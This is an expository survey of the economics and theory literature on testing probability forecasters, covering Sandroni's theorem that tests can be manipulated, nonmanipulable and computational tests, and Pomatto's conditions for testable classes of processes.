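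Forecasts of 0% and 100% look absurd for uncertain weather, and a tester who also sorted the days by forecast would quickly find rain after a forecast of 0%. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) let the tester use any countable list of rules and sort the days that each rule counts into groups with similar forecasts. The argument of Oakes and Dawid now defeats any method without randomness, so the forecaster again has to draw forecasts at random. An uninformed forecaster who does this can still match the frequency of rain in every group that keeps growing, whatever the weather.

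Applying every conceivable checking rule doesn't solve the problem, because informed forecasters would then fail too. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of heads on each toss of a fair coin. For any sequence of tosses, some rule happens to count exactly the tosses that land heads, and on those tosses the frequency of heads is 100%. Each rule by itself would almost certainly pass the informed forecaster, but there are uncountably many rules, and for every sequence at least one of them fails the forecaster. Lehrer conjectured that any set of checking rules that is fair to informed forecasters can also be manipulated by an uninformed one.

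### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that replacing the comparison of averages and frequencies with a cleverer statistic makes no difference if the test is finite and passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra state the theorem as follows.

Suppose a test ends after *n* outcomes and, with probability 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about how the outcomes are generated can randomise their forecasts so that they pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of *n* outcomes.

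If the tester sets ε at 5%, an uninformed forecaster can therefore pass at least 95% of the time. Even an informed forecaster who passes every time would have a pass rate at most five percentage points higher.

A one-day test shows how the tester is constrained. If the forecaster says *p* and it rains, the tester may fail the forecaster only if *p* is at most 5%. Otherwise an informed forecaster who correctly said *p* would fail more than 5% of the time. Likewise, the tester may fail the forecaster on a dry day only if *p* is at least 95%. Anyone who says 50% therefore passes whether or not it rains. Over more days, the tester can look for many more patterns, and it is no longer obvious what the forecaster should say, but the theorem guarantees that a suitable strategy exists.

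The proof follows Hart's argument for calibration, except that the forecaster's goal is to pass the test rather than to achieve a low ECE. The forecaster plays against an opponent who chooses the sequence of outcomes.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because the game is effectively finite. A plan specifies the probability the forecaster announces after every possible history, and there are infinitely many plans because a probability can be any number from 0 to 1. But plans that pass on the same sequences are interchangeable in this game, and because there are only 2ⁿ sequences, there are only finitely many sets of sequences on which a plan can pass. Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem, proved by Ky Fan in 1953, that also covers many games with infinitely many plans.

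Now suppose, as in Hart's proof, that the opponent must announce a mixed strategy first. This strategy gives a probability to each sequence of outcomes, so it is an outcome process, and the forecaster can report its true probabilities. The test passes such reports with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a single mixed strategy that passes with at least that probability on every sequence.

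Foster and Vohra suggest that the deeper reason for the result is that a lottery over outcome processes is also an outcome process. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin to choose between a wet climate, where the chance of rain is 80% every day, and a dry one, where it is 20%. A forecaster who knows about the toss but not its result should say 50% on the first day, and 68% on the second if it rained on the first. Both forecasts are correct for the process as a whole, although neither matches the daily chance of rain in either climate. A test that passes forecasters who give the true probabilities must therefore accept them, so the opponent gains nothing by randomising over processes. If the tester could rule out such mixtures in advance, the forecaster might no longer be able to pass by forecasting the mixture, which is why assumptions about the outcome process can restore a test's power.

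Sandroni's tests use only the forecasts that the forecaster actually makes. A stricter tester could demand the whole plan before the first day, including what the forecaster would say after weather that never occurs. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that even this demand doesn't let the tester reliably expose an uninformed forecaster by any fixed date. If a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with probability 1 − ε, then an uninformed forecaster can choose a complete plan at random and avoid failing within any fixed number of days with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, on every sequence of weather.

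### Beating a benchmark

Although the theorem does not specify the forecaster's strategy, Pomatto gives an example in which it is simple. The tester chooses a benchmark process that gives every history of *n* days a positive probability. The forecaster also announces a process, and passes if the observed weather was more probable under that process than under the benchmark. Beating the benchmark in this likelihood-ratio test seems to require some skill.

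The uninformed forecaster picks one of the 2ⁿ histories uniformly at random and announces the benchmark conditioned on that history not occurring. This moves the chosen history's probability to the others in proportion to their benchmark probabilities, so each of them becomes slightly more probable than under the benchmark. The forecaster fails only if the chosen history occurs, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the weather does.

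Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin toss on each of ten days, so each of the 1,024 histories has probability 1/1,024. If the forecaster excludes one history, each of the others has probability 1/1,023. The forecaster then beats the benchmark by a factor of only 1.001, but does so with probability 99.9%.

The daily forecasts look ordinary. On day one, the forecaster gives the first outcome of the excluded history a 49.95% chance. Once the weather departs from that history, usually within a day or two, the forecaster says 50% for the rest of the test. The forecasts move noticeably away from 50% only if the weather keeps following the excluded history. In that case, the forecaster gives the next matching outcome a 43% chance on day eight, 33% on day nine and zero on day ten.

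An informed forecaster can do worse on this test. If the weather really is a series of fair coin tosses, an honest expert announces the benchmark, so the two probabilities are equal and the expert fails every time. The test can therefore fail a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, and making it stricter harms only the honest forecaster.

The tester could instead require the observed history to be at least 20 times as probable under the forecaster's process as under the benchmark, a fair coin. This stops the uninformed forecaster. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one in 20 of the possible histories can meet this requirement for any given process, and no strategy can guarantee a pass rate above 5%. But an expert who correctly reports fair coin tosses, or something close to them, also fails. This threshold is fair only if the tester knows that the true process is far from the benchmark.

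### Tests without a deadline

Sandroni's theorem applies to tests of any length fixed in advance. A tester might hope to do better by setting no deadline and looking for errors until one appears. The forecaster then passes only if no error ever appears. Foster and Vohra note that this arrangement fits Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never finally confirm it.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that removing the deadline doesn't help the tester if the test is future-independent, meaning that any decision to fail the forecaster on a given day must depend only on outcomes and predictions up to that day. The test may consider what the forecaster would have predicted after different weather, but not predictions about later days. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with probability 1 − ε, then for any δ > 0, an uninformed forecaster can pass with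 probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every infinite sequence of outcomes.

The proof now needs more care because there are infinitely many sequences, so the game is no longer finite. Fan's theorem still applies if a small change to the forecaster's plan can't turn a failure into a pass. Future-independence guarantees this, because a failure on a given day depends on finitely many predictions, and any plan with the same predictions up to that day fails too. Olszewski and Sandroni also restrict the forecaster to a finite set of probabilities each day. They make this set finer so quickly that the total rounding changes the probability of any event by less than δ. The forecaster can therefore still imitate any process almost perfectly, and the rounding accounts for the δ in the theorem.

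One of the tests covered compares each forecaster with a distorted copy. The copy adds 10 percentage points to every forecast up to 50% and subtracts 10 points from every higher forecast. The forecaster passes only if the probability that the copy gave to the observed weather becomes vanishingly small compared with the probability that the forecaster gave it. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, because the true probabilities eventually beat any rival forecasts that stay 10 points away from them. An uninformed forecaster can also pass, with probability as close to one as desired, whatever the weather, by choosing a plan at random, even though such a forecaster seems to have no way of knowing whether the original or the copy will do better.

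Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, dropped the requirement that failure happen on some particular day, so the verdict may depend on the whole infinite record of forecasts and outcomes. A tester could ask, for instance, whether the frequency of rain on the 30% days converges to 30%, which no finite record can settle. Shmaya proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any such test that passes the truth, again with an arbitrarily small loss δ, if the test is Borel. A test is Borel if one can build its pass condition from statements about finite records, using "and", "or" and "not" at most countably many times at each step. The convergence condition is Borel because it says that for every tolerance there is some day after which the gap between the frequency and 30% always stays within the tolerance.

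For these tests, Shmaya replaces the single choice of a plan and a sequence with a day-by-day game in which the opponent can react to earlier forecasts. In 1998, Donald Martin proved a counterpart of the minimax theorem for such games when the winning condition is Borel. As before, against a known opponent, the forecaster reports the opponent's chance of rain, rounded to a fraction. Shmaya also extends the result to forecasters who predict several days at a time, so asking each morning for the probabilities of all possible weather over the coming week doesn't protect the tester either.

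Shmaya found a non-Borel test that an uninformed forecaster can't pass. It uses an uncountable set of infinite sequences, *M*, which has probability zero under every process that gives each individual sequence probability zero. The forecaster fails if the weather follows a sequence in *M* to which the forecasts gave probability zero.

An informed forecaster passes with probability one, because the true process produces a sequence in *M* only if it gives that particular sequence positive probability. An uninformed forecaster may choose among many plans, but together these plans give positive probability to only countably many sequences. Since *M* is uncountable, it contains a sequence on which this forecaster is certain to fail.

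Shmaya's proof that *M* exists relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. In one version of set theory without this axiom, every test that passes the truth is manipulable, so the exception depends on which axioms one accepts. It is also no use in practice, because a tester would have no way to construct *M* and would need an infinite record to reach a verdict.

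### Secret tests

All these strategies depend on the test, so a tester might try to keep it secret. Suppose the tester draws one of ten tests at random after receiving the forecasts, and each of the ten passes the truth with probability at least 1 − ε. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat the draw and the tests together as a single test. An informed forecaster passes this combined test with probability at least 1 − ε. By the same minimax argument as before, an uninformed forecaster who knows the ten tests and their chances of being drawn can pass with the same probability, averaged over the draw. For checking rules, Lehrer proved the stronger result that if the tester draws a rule from a known distribution, a single deterministic forecasting method passes almost every rule the tester could have drawn.

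The forecaster needs to know the chances. A two-day example from Olszewski and Sandroni, adapted here to ten days, shows why. There are 1,024 possible histories, and the tester has a separate test for each. The test for a given history fails the forecaster only if that history occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below 5%. Each test passes an informed forecaster at least 95% of the time.

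A forecaster who knows which test the tester has chosen can give that test's history a probability of 5% and never fail. If the tester draws the test at random, with each test equally likely, even a forecaster without a strategy will rarely fail, because failing requires the drawn history to occur. The probability of that is 1/1,024, whatever the weather.

The forecaster is vulnerable only to a tester who chooses the right test. Under any process, at most 20 histories can have a probability of 5% or more. So however the forecaster randomises, at least one of the 1,024 possible histories has at most a 20 in 1,024 chance (about 2%) of being given a probability that high. If the tester secretly chose the test for this history, and the history then occurs, the forecaster fails about 98% of the time. To arrange this deliberately, the tester would have to predict both the forecaster's method and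 ten days of weather.

Olszewski and Sandroni use their two-day version to study a game in which tester and forecaster choose at the same time. Success is the forecaster's probability of passing the test under the worst history. The forecaster can raise this probability to almost 3/8 by correctly anticipating how the tester will choose, but a tester who anticipates the forecaster can hold it to 2/8. The game has no equilibrium, because whichever side is anticipated would want to change its choice. Secrecy can therefore protect a tester whose choices the forecaster misjudges, but the tester can't count on it if the forecaster can infer the likely tests from past practice or published standards.

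### Does the worst case matter?

The theorems guarantee the forecaster a minimum chance of passing on every sequence, including the worst one. Assuming a hostile opponent only makes the forecaster's task harder, so the guarantee still holds for the weather, which isn't an opponent and rarely produces the worst sequence.

Olszewski and Sandroni model the problem as a contract in which the tester pays a fee for a forecast and imposes a penalty if the forecast later fails the test. Suppose the penalty is worth $1,000 to the forecaster and the test passes a true forecast with probability 95%. An informed forecaster expects to lose at most $50, so a $50 fee is enough to make the contract attractive under any outcome process. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case can also limit the expected loss to $50, or slightly more if the test has no deadline, and will accept any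 fee above that. Raising the penalty to $10,000 doesn't separate the two, because the fee needed to attract every informed forecaster rises to $500, and the uninformed forecaster will then accept that contract too.

Relaxing the worst-case standard, so that the forecaster must pass only on likely sequences, makes matters worse for the tester. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows this for any test that passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, including tests with unlimited data that are not manipulable under the worst-case standard. For any fixed outcome process, the forecaster can choose plans at random so that the chance of passing is as close to 1 − ε as desired on a set of sequences whose probability under that process is as close to one as desired. The same holds for any finite number of processes at once. A test may still catch this forecaster on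 some sequences, but those sequences are extremely unlikely under all of these processes.

### Finding the strategy

A more serious objection is that the general proofs don't construct the strategy. Shmaya acknowledges this about his own proof and contrasts it with Lehrer's, which does construct one. For a finite test, one could in principle list the sets of sequences on which different plans pass and solve the resulting game. But ten days give 1,024 possible sequences and up to 2 to the power 1,024 such sets, a number with 309 digits.

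The forecaster can avoid this calculation for many tests. Foster and Hart's strategy for calibration, Lehrer's weighted sum and Pomatto's excluded history all specify what the forecaster should say. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys a more general method, first proposed by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, which yields strategies for many versions of calibration.

The method treats a test as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one dollar and each day chooses a stake, which may depend on the forecast. The sceptic's gain is

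stake × (outcome − forecast)

so a positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one a bet against it. The tester fails the forecaster if the sceptic, without ever going into debt, turns the dollar into 20. Against an informed forecaster every bet is fair, so the sceptic can do this with probability at most 1/20, and the test passes the truth with probability at least 95%.

Suppose the forecaster knows how the sceptic chooses stakes, and the stake changes continuously with the forecast. If the sceptic would bet on rain after any forecast below 60% and against it after any forecast above 60%, the forecaster says 60%, and the stake is zero. If the sceptic would bet the same way at every forecast, the forecaster says 100% when the bet is on rain and 0% when it is against, as in smooth calibration, and the sceptic can't win. The sceptic's capital therefore never rises above the original dollar,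 whatever the outcomes, and the forecaster doesn't need to randomize.

With this recipe, the forecaster can pass every betting test with continuous stakes, as long as they can work out the stakes in time. Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a passing strategy exists for any finite test, but it gives no upper bound on the computing power needed to find one.

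## Which tests cannot be gamed, and what do they cost?

A tester who assumes nothing about the outcome process can still escape Sandroni's theorem by both asking for more than the forecasts actually made and continuing the test forever, so that a pass never becomes final. Neither change is enough alone, as this table shows for tests that pass the truth.

| What the tester sees | Every pass becomes final at some date | A pass may never become final |
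|---|---|---|
| Only the forecasts actually made | Manipulable | Manipulable |
| Forecasts for every possible history | Manipulable | Some tests are not manipulable |

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) proved both entries in the bottom row in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. The top row follows from results in the previous section, if we leave aside Shmaya's test with the set *M*. A tester can also rely on the limits of the forecaster's computer without making either of these changes.

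### A full theory

In this literature, a theory is a plan of forecasts for every possible history, which the forecaster hands over before the first day. A theory for thirty days contains more than a billion probabilities, too many to list. In practice the tester would need the forecaster's computer program, which a forecaster who relies on judgement doesn't have.

A theory includes predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who has the whole theory can reject it today because of this prediction, before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow.

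### Small sets that are almost certain

The economists Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed the first test of this kind in a 2006 paper. Their test assigns each theory a set of infinite weather sequences that has probability one under the theory but is "topologically small". The forecaster passes if the actual weather sequence is in the set. Most other theories, with "most" also meant topologically, give the set probability zero, so Foster and Vohra liken it to a signature that is hard to copy.

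A set of weather sequences is nowhere dense if, whatever the weather has been so far, some finite run of further weather would rule out every sequence in the set. For example, the set of sequences in which it never rains two days in a row is nowhere dense, because two wet days in a row would rule out all of them. A set is topologically small, or first-category, if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets.

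A small set can still have probability one. If each day's weather is a fair coin toss, the frequency of rain converges to 50% with probability one. In every sequence where it converges, the frequency stays between 40% and 60% from some day onwards. For any given starting day, the sequences that stay within these limits are nowhere dense, because a long enough wet spell can push the frequency above 60% after any history. There are only countably many starting days, so the sequences that converge to 50% form a small set. The set is small in the sense that an opponent who chooses the weather can easily avoid it, even though random weather falls outside it with probability zero.

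Sandroni pointed out that a forecaster who draws a theory at random can pass some tests of this kind. In response, *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) added a Lusin set, an uncountable set of sequences that shares only countably many members with any small set. If the weather follows a sequence in the Lusin set, the forecaster passes only if the theory gave that exact sequence a positive probability. The change removes at most countably many sequences from each theory's passing set, and the theory gives each of them probability zero, so an informed forecaster still passes. An uninformed forecaster fails on some sequences for the same reason as with Shmaya's set *M*.

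Dekel and Feinberg show that a Lusin set exists by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. This makes the test impossible to apply even in simple cases. Suppose the forecaster says 50% every day and the weather repeats a three-day cycle of one dry day and two wet ones. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no researcher could work out whether the forecaster passes.

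### An explicit test

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test needs no Lusin set, and they give explicit formulas for it. A simplified piece of it, with a 5% chance of failing an informed forecaster, shows how it works:

1. The tester uses the theory to calculate the chance that the first *t* days are dry and it rains at some later time. This chance falls towards zero as *t* increases.
2. The tester finds the smallest *t*, starting from zero, for which the chance is at most 5%.
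3. The forecaster fails if the first *t* days are dry and it rains afterwards.

An informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, because the tester chose *t* to ensure this. The value of *t* depends on the theory:

| Chance of rain under the theory | Dry days needed before rain counts as failure |
|---|---|
| 50% every day | 5 |
| 1% every day | 299 |
| 1% for ten days, then 0% forever | 5 |
| 0.0001% every day | About 3 million |
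| 0% every day | 0 |

Suppose the first nine days are dry and it rains on the tenth. The forecasters in the second and third rows both said 1% on each of the ten days, but only the one in the third row fails. Their results differ because they would have made different forecasts if the dry weather had continued, so the tester needs the full theory.

An uninformed forecaster can't manipulate this test. Every theory has a finite *t*, so however the forecaster draws a theory at random, there is some number of days *T* such that *t* ≤ *T* with probability at least 99%. If it stays dry for *T* days and then rains, the forecaster fails with at least that probability.

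So far, the forecaster can fail only on sequences that begin with a long dry spell. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the idea to dry spells that begin after any history. They list all the sequences that eventually stay dry forever and divide the permitted error among them, giving each sequence half the share of the one before. They then run the test with total errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and fail only a forecaster who fails every version. An informed forecaster passes this test with probability one, while an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail on every sequence outside some topologically small set.

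This test is lenient towards ordinary mistakes. If the tester orders the list by the date of the last wet day, a forecaster who says 50% every day fails only if infinitely many extremely long dry spells occur. A spell that starts after rain on day 10, for example, would have to last beyond day 512 to count. The forecaster therefore passes when the weather follows the three-day cycle, even though it rains on two days out of three and a calibration test would quickly detect the error.

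Olszewski and Sandroni suggest that their test could be added to another, such as calibration. The combined test cannot be manipulated, and it fails informed forecasters no more often than the other test does alone. They do not claim that their own test is likely to catch an uninformed forecaster, and they don't confidently recommend using it.

### Waiting without a deadline

The full test produces a result only after infinitely many days. Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a version that rejects a false theory at a finite date, but this version has a small chance of failing an informed forecaster. The simplified test above already works this way, since the forecaster fails on the first wet day after the required dry spell.

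The tester can't know how long this will take. A forecaster who gives a 0.0001% chance of rain every day is safe from the simplified test for about three million days, or more than 8,000 years, whatever the weather. A lower figure would keep the forecaster safe for longer, but the first wet day would refute a theory that puts the chance at 0%.

The same abrupt change occurs in every nonmanipulable test. An uninformed forecaster can put off rejection beyond any date fixed in advance, but Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the forecaster must tailor the strategy to that date. As the date moves later, these strategies approach a limit, but the limiting strategy does not put off rejection forever. So however long a forecaster goes without being rejected, the tester cannot rule out that the forecaster is uninformed and planned for that length of time.

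Waiting also affects the contract from the previous section, with its $1,000 penalty for failing. If the test is nonmanipulable and wrongly fails an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, every informed forecaster will accept the contract for a $100 fee. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case will refuse, because under some weather the penalty is almost certain. But Olszewski and Sandroni assume that forecasters don't discount the future, so the forecaster must fear a penalty thousands of years away as much as one due tomorrow. A less pessimistic uninformed forecaster might also accept the contract, considering the weather that leads to the penalty too unlikely to worry about.

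### Falsifiability

Popper required that a scientific theory be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it outright. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, modelled this requirement as a contract in which a tester pays an expert for a theory according to how it fares against the data. They found that requiring falsifiable theories does not separate informed experts from strategic uninformed ones.

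The excluded-history strategy from the previous section suggests why. It produces a falsifiable theory, but the weather is very unlikely to falsify it. After ruling out one random history for the first 10 days, the forecaster can rule out one for the next 11 days, one for the 12 days after that, and so on. At every point some possible future weather would contradict the theory, but the chance that the weather ever does so is below 1/512.

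Olszewski and Sandroni also found that some contracts based on refutation, a broader idea than outright contradiction, can separate informed from uninformed experts, but no contract based on verification can. This fits the bottom row of the table, where the tester gains power only by giving up final acceptance. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) defend Popper's criterion in a different setting, arguing that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information.

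### A test that requires factoring

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that runs quickly, but an uninformed forecaster can pass it only by solving a hard computational problem. The test reaches a verdict by a deadline and uses only the forecasts actually made.

The test treats wet and dry days as the binary digits 1 and 0. With a permitted error of 5%, it works as follows:

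1. Read the first block of outcomes as a number, and the rest as a list of its prime factors, largest first.
2. If the list is not the correct factorisation, pass the forecaster.
3. If it is correct, multiply the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the observed digits of the factors. The result is the forecast probability of the whole list, given the number.
4. Fail the forecaster if this probability is below 5%.

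Suppose each number takes four digits, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, and the weather is 1111 0101 0011, which encodes 15, 5 and 3. A forecaster who says 50% every day gives the last eight digits a probability of 1/256 and fails. A forecaster who can factor 15 works out the last eight digits after the first four days and forecasts them with certainty. This forecaster passes even if the weather turns out differently, because a forecaster can fail only when the weather encodes a correct factorisation.

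An informed forecaster who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass the test because each number has only one correct list of factors. If the true probability of that list is below 5%, the list appears less than 5% of the time. If the probability is 5% or more, the forecaster can't fail.

An uninformed forecaster with a program that passes the test on every sequence could use it to factor large numbers. The forecaster enters a large number as the first block of weather. The correct factors might come next, so to pass, the program must give them a probability of at least 5%. The forecaster then draws the next digit at random using the program's forecast, enters it as the observed outcome, and repeats this to the end of the list. Each attempt has at least a 5% chance of producing the correct factors, which can be checked by multiplication. After 60 attempts, the chance of having found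 them is above 95%.

Fortnow and Vohra think a fast method of factoring is unlikely to exist, and many encryption systems depend on there being none. They also designed a test based on problems thought to be much harder than factoring, which include everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The outcomes in this test form a dialogue in which a prover convinces a verifier that an answer is correct, and the forecaster must predict the prover's replies. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms.

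The usual calibration tests are easy to manipulate with the quick strategies described earlier, so that conclusion is too broad. The factoring test would not help a weather service either, because real weather data will almost never encode a number followed by its factors, and nearly every forecaster would pass. A tester benefits only if outcomes regularly reveal the answers to hard computations, and must assume that the forecaster can't do them.

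Honest experts can also fail the test, because "passing the truth" protects only forecasters who can calculate the true probabilities. Suppose the outcomes are the product of two large, secretly chosen primes, followed by the primes themselves. An expert may know this procedure but not the primes. Once the product appears, the true probabilities put all the weight on its two factors, but the expert can't compute those factors and fails along with everyone else.

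### Tests that no program can manipulate

Fortnow and Vohra also showed that a tester who knows a forecasting program can catch it with a little more computing power than the program uses. If the program doesn't randomise, the tester runs it in advance and picks, for each day, an outcome that the program gives a probability of at most 50%. The program's forecasts then give the resulting ten-day history a probability of at most 1/1,024. If the weather follows that history, the program fails the previous section's test for a single history, which requires a forecast probability of at least 5%.

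Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, extended this idea to all programs at once. They number every possible program and prepare a history for each one. The first program receives half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total stays within 5%. Some programs never finish their calculations, and no general method can identify them in advance. The test therefore runs each simulation for a limited time and resumes it later. If a dangerous history has already occurred by the time the simulation finishes, the forecaster fails then.

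Every forecasting program, including any that randomises, has some possible weather under which it fails this test with probability above 95%. The test uses only actual forecasts, but a pass never becomes final. Such a test is manipulable, as the table's top row shows, but only by a forecaster who can do more than any computer. On the first day this forecaster must choose a forecast that leaves a way to pass at every later date. Hu and Shmaya proved that an imaginary machine able to tell which programs eventually stop could do this for any test that a computer can run.

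If the test has a deadline, an ordinary program can find a passing strategy by searching a finite list, although the search may take impractically long. The tester therefore has to assume a limit on the forecaster's speed, as Fortnow and Vohra do.

*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) shows that no single algorithm that uses past outcomes and random numbers, but not its own earlier forecasts, can stay calibrated on every sequence under all efficiently computable checking rules. These include rules that depend on the forecasts.

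Hu and Shmaya's test would take far too long to be practical. The history for program number *m* lasts more than *m* days. If the tester numbers programs in order of length, a 100-character program would have a number more than 200 digits long. A tester could shorten the wait by putting suspected methods first, but would then have to guess the forecaster's method, and the weather would still have to follow the prepared history.

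### When the outcomes are easy to compute

These computational tests catch the forecaster only when the outcomes are hard enough to predict. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) considers outcomes generated by an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the record. It shows that for every efficient test that reliably passes forecasters who know the algorithm, some efficient forecaster who knows nothing about it can also pass with high probability.

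This result is consistent with the factoring test if the algorithm must calculate each day's chances from the public record alone. It is easy to pick two primes, multiply them and publish the primes, but someone who sees only the product has to factor it.

The later result therefore shows that Fortnow and Vohra's tests offer much less protection than they seemed to. Limiting the forecaster's computing power helps only if an efficient forecaster cannot calculate the true probabilities from past outcomes, so a tester who relies on this limit is making an assumption about the process that generates the outcomes.

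## How much must the tester know about the outcomes?

The tester can make an assumption about the outcomes instead of limiting the forecaster's computing power. Suppose the tester knows that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the other days, but doesn't know what that chance is. The forecaster must then announce a single rate, such as 70%, and the tester can fail anyone who doesn't. The strategies from the earlier sections no longer work, because the forecaster can't hedge from day to day or exclude one history at random.

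This tester relies on a restricted class, a set of outcome processes that the tester believes contains the true one. Pomatto calls a class testable if, for every error rate ε > 0, there is a test with three properties:

1. The number of days before the verdict depends only on the process the forecaster announces.
2. If the true process is in the class, a forecaster who announces it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
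3. However an uninformed forecaster randomises, there is some process in the class under which they pass with probability at most ε.

### One unknown rate

The class of fixed rates is testable. The tester compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who knows that the rate is fixed but regards all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The forecaster passes if the observed weather was more probable under the announced rate than under the rival's forecasts.

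Under the benchmark, every number of wet days from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). The benchmark is equivalent to drawing *n* + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the rate, and each of the others decides one day, with rain if it is below the rate. The number of wet days is then the number of draws below the first, which is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks.

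The announced rate and the benchmark both treat histories with the same number of wet days as equally probable, so only that number matters. A forecaster who announces 70% gives *k* wet days the probability

*C*(*n*, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n* − *k*)

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of *n*. The forecaster passes if this is more than 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.99% for 100 days. The forecaster gives 61 wet days a probability of 1.30% and 60 wet days only 0.85%. At the other end, 79 wet days have a probability of 1.24% and 80 have 0.76%. So the forecaster passes if it rains on 61 to 79 days.

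| Days | Wet days that pass | Chance of failing if the rate is 70% | Chance of passing if the rate is 71% | Chance of passing under the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 to 79 | 3.7% | 96% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 6,863 to 7,136 | 0.3% | 79% | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 698,314 to 701,685 | 0.02% | almost 0 | 0.3% |

The last column is the share of possible counts that pass, such as 19 out of 101 in the first row. It is also the forecaster's chance of passing, averaged over all true rates. If that average is 18.8%, the chance must be 18.8% or lower for at least one rate, so the tester need not believe that the rate is drawn at random.

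A forecaster can't get around this by choosing the announced rate at random. Over 100 days, at most 21 of the 101 possible counts pass for any announced rate, and this maximum occurs near 50%. Averaged evenly over the possible true rates, a forecaster who picks a rate at random therefore passes at most 21% of the time, so there is at least one true rate under which they pass no more often than that. To bring this limit below 5%, the tester needs about 3,100 days. In the earlier test against a fixed benchmark, an uninformed forecaster could pass 99.9% of the time after ten days.

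A forecaster needs more precise knowledge to pass the test as the record grows. One who says 70% when the rate is 71% will probably pass after 10,000 days, but has almost no chance after a million. Pomatto shows that, for fixed rates, the test is also effective against partly informed forecasters. For example, a forecaster might know only that the rate is between 69% and 71%. After a million days, an announced rate passes only if it is within about 0.17 percentage points of the observed frequency, so a random guess between 69% and 71% passes about 17% of the time. The chance falls further with more days.

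### When is a class testable?

Pomatto's general answer uses the total variation distance between two processes, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the processes are identical, and 1 if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. The distance between a 70% rate and the benchmark is 0.963 − 0.188, or about 0.77, over the first 100 days, and 0.97 over 10,000 days. With unlimited data it is 1, because the long-run frequency is exactly 70% with probability one under the announced rate and probability zero under the benchmark.

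A prior draws a process from the class at random. Averaging the processes according to the prior gives another process, the average forecast. The benchmark above is the average forecast for a uniform prior over rates. By Pomatto's theorem, a class is testable exactly when, for every ε > 0, some prior has an average forecast at least 1 − ε away from every member of the class. The prior may also include limits of members, which are processes that members can approximate as closely as one likes over any fixed number of days.

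Suppose such a prior exists, with distances above 1 − ε. The tester waits long enough for this gap to show in the first days of the record, and passes the forecaster if the history was more probable under the announced process than under the average forecast. The total probability of the passing histories is then higher under the announced process than under the average forecast by more than 1 − ε. It must therefore be above 1 − ε under the announced process, so a forecaster who announces the true process passes with at least that probability, and below ε under the average forecast. If the average forecast were the true process, a forecaster would pass with probability no higher than ε, even by picking an announcement at random. Since the average forecast is a mixture of members, or a limit of such mixtures, at least one member must give the forecaster who picks at random a chance below ε.

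Conversely, suppose the tester has a test with the three properties. By the minimax theorem, as in Sandroni's proof, there is a single prior such that no announcement passes with probability above ε when outcomes follow the prior's average forecast. But every member passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true. So the probability that a member passes is at least 1 − 2ε higher when that member is true than when outcomes follow the average forecast.

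The distance matters because an uninformed forecaster can pass by guessing. If a class has ten processes that are easy to tell apart, their average is at a distance of about 0.9 from each, and a forecaster who picks one at random passes about one time in ten. With two processes, as Olszewski and Sandroni note, a guess succeeds about half the time, and with one process the forecaster can just announce it.

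### Convex and compact classes

A class is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. In this setting, it is compact if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If a class is both, every average forecast is a member, so its distance to the nearest member is zero and the class is not testable. Olszewski and Sandroni had already proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any finite test for such a class almost as often as an informed one. The class of all processes is convex and compact, so Sandroni's theorem is a special case.

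Removing some mixtures from a class is not enough to make it testable. Pomatto gives the example of all processes in which the first day's chance of rain is below 25% or above 75%. This class isn't convex, since a mixture could give 50%. But any mixture is within about 0.25 of some member, because the forecaster can change the first day's chance without changing the conditional forecasts for later days. A convex class can also be testable if it lacks some limits. The rule for contracts that pay the forecaster is different and depends only on convexity.

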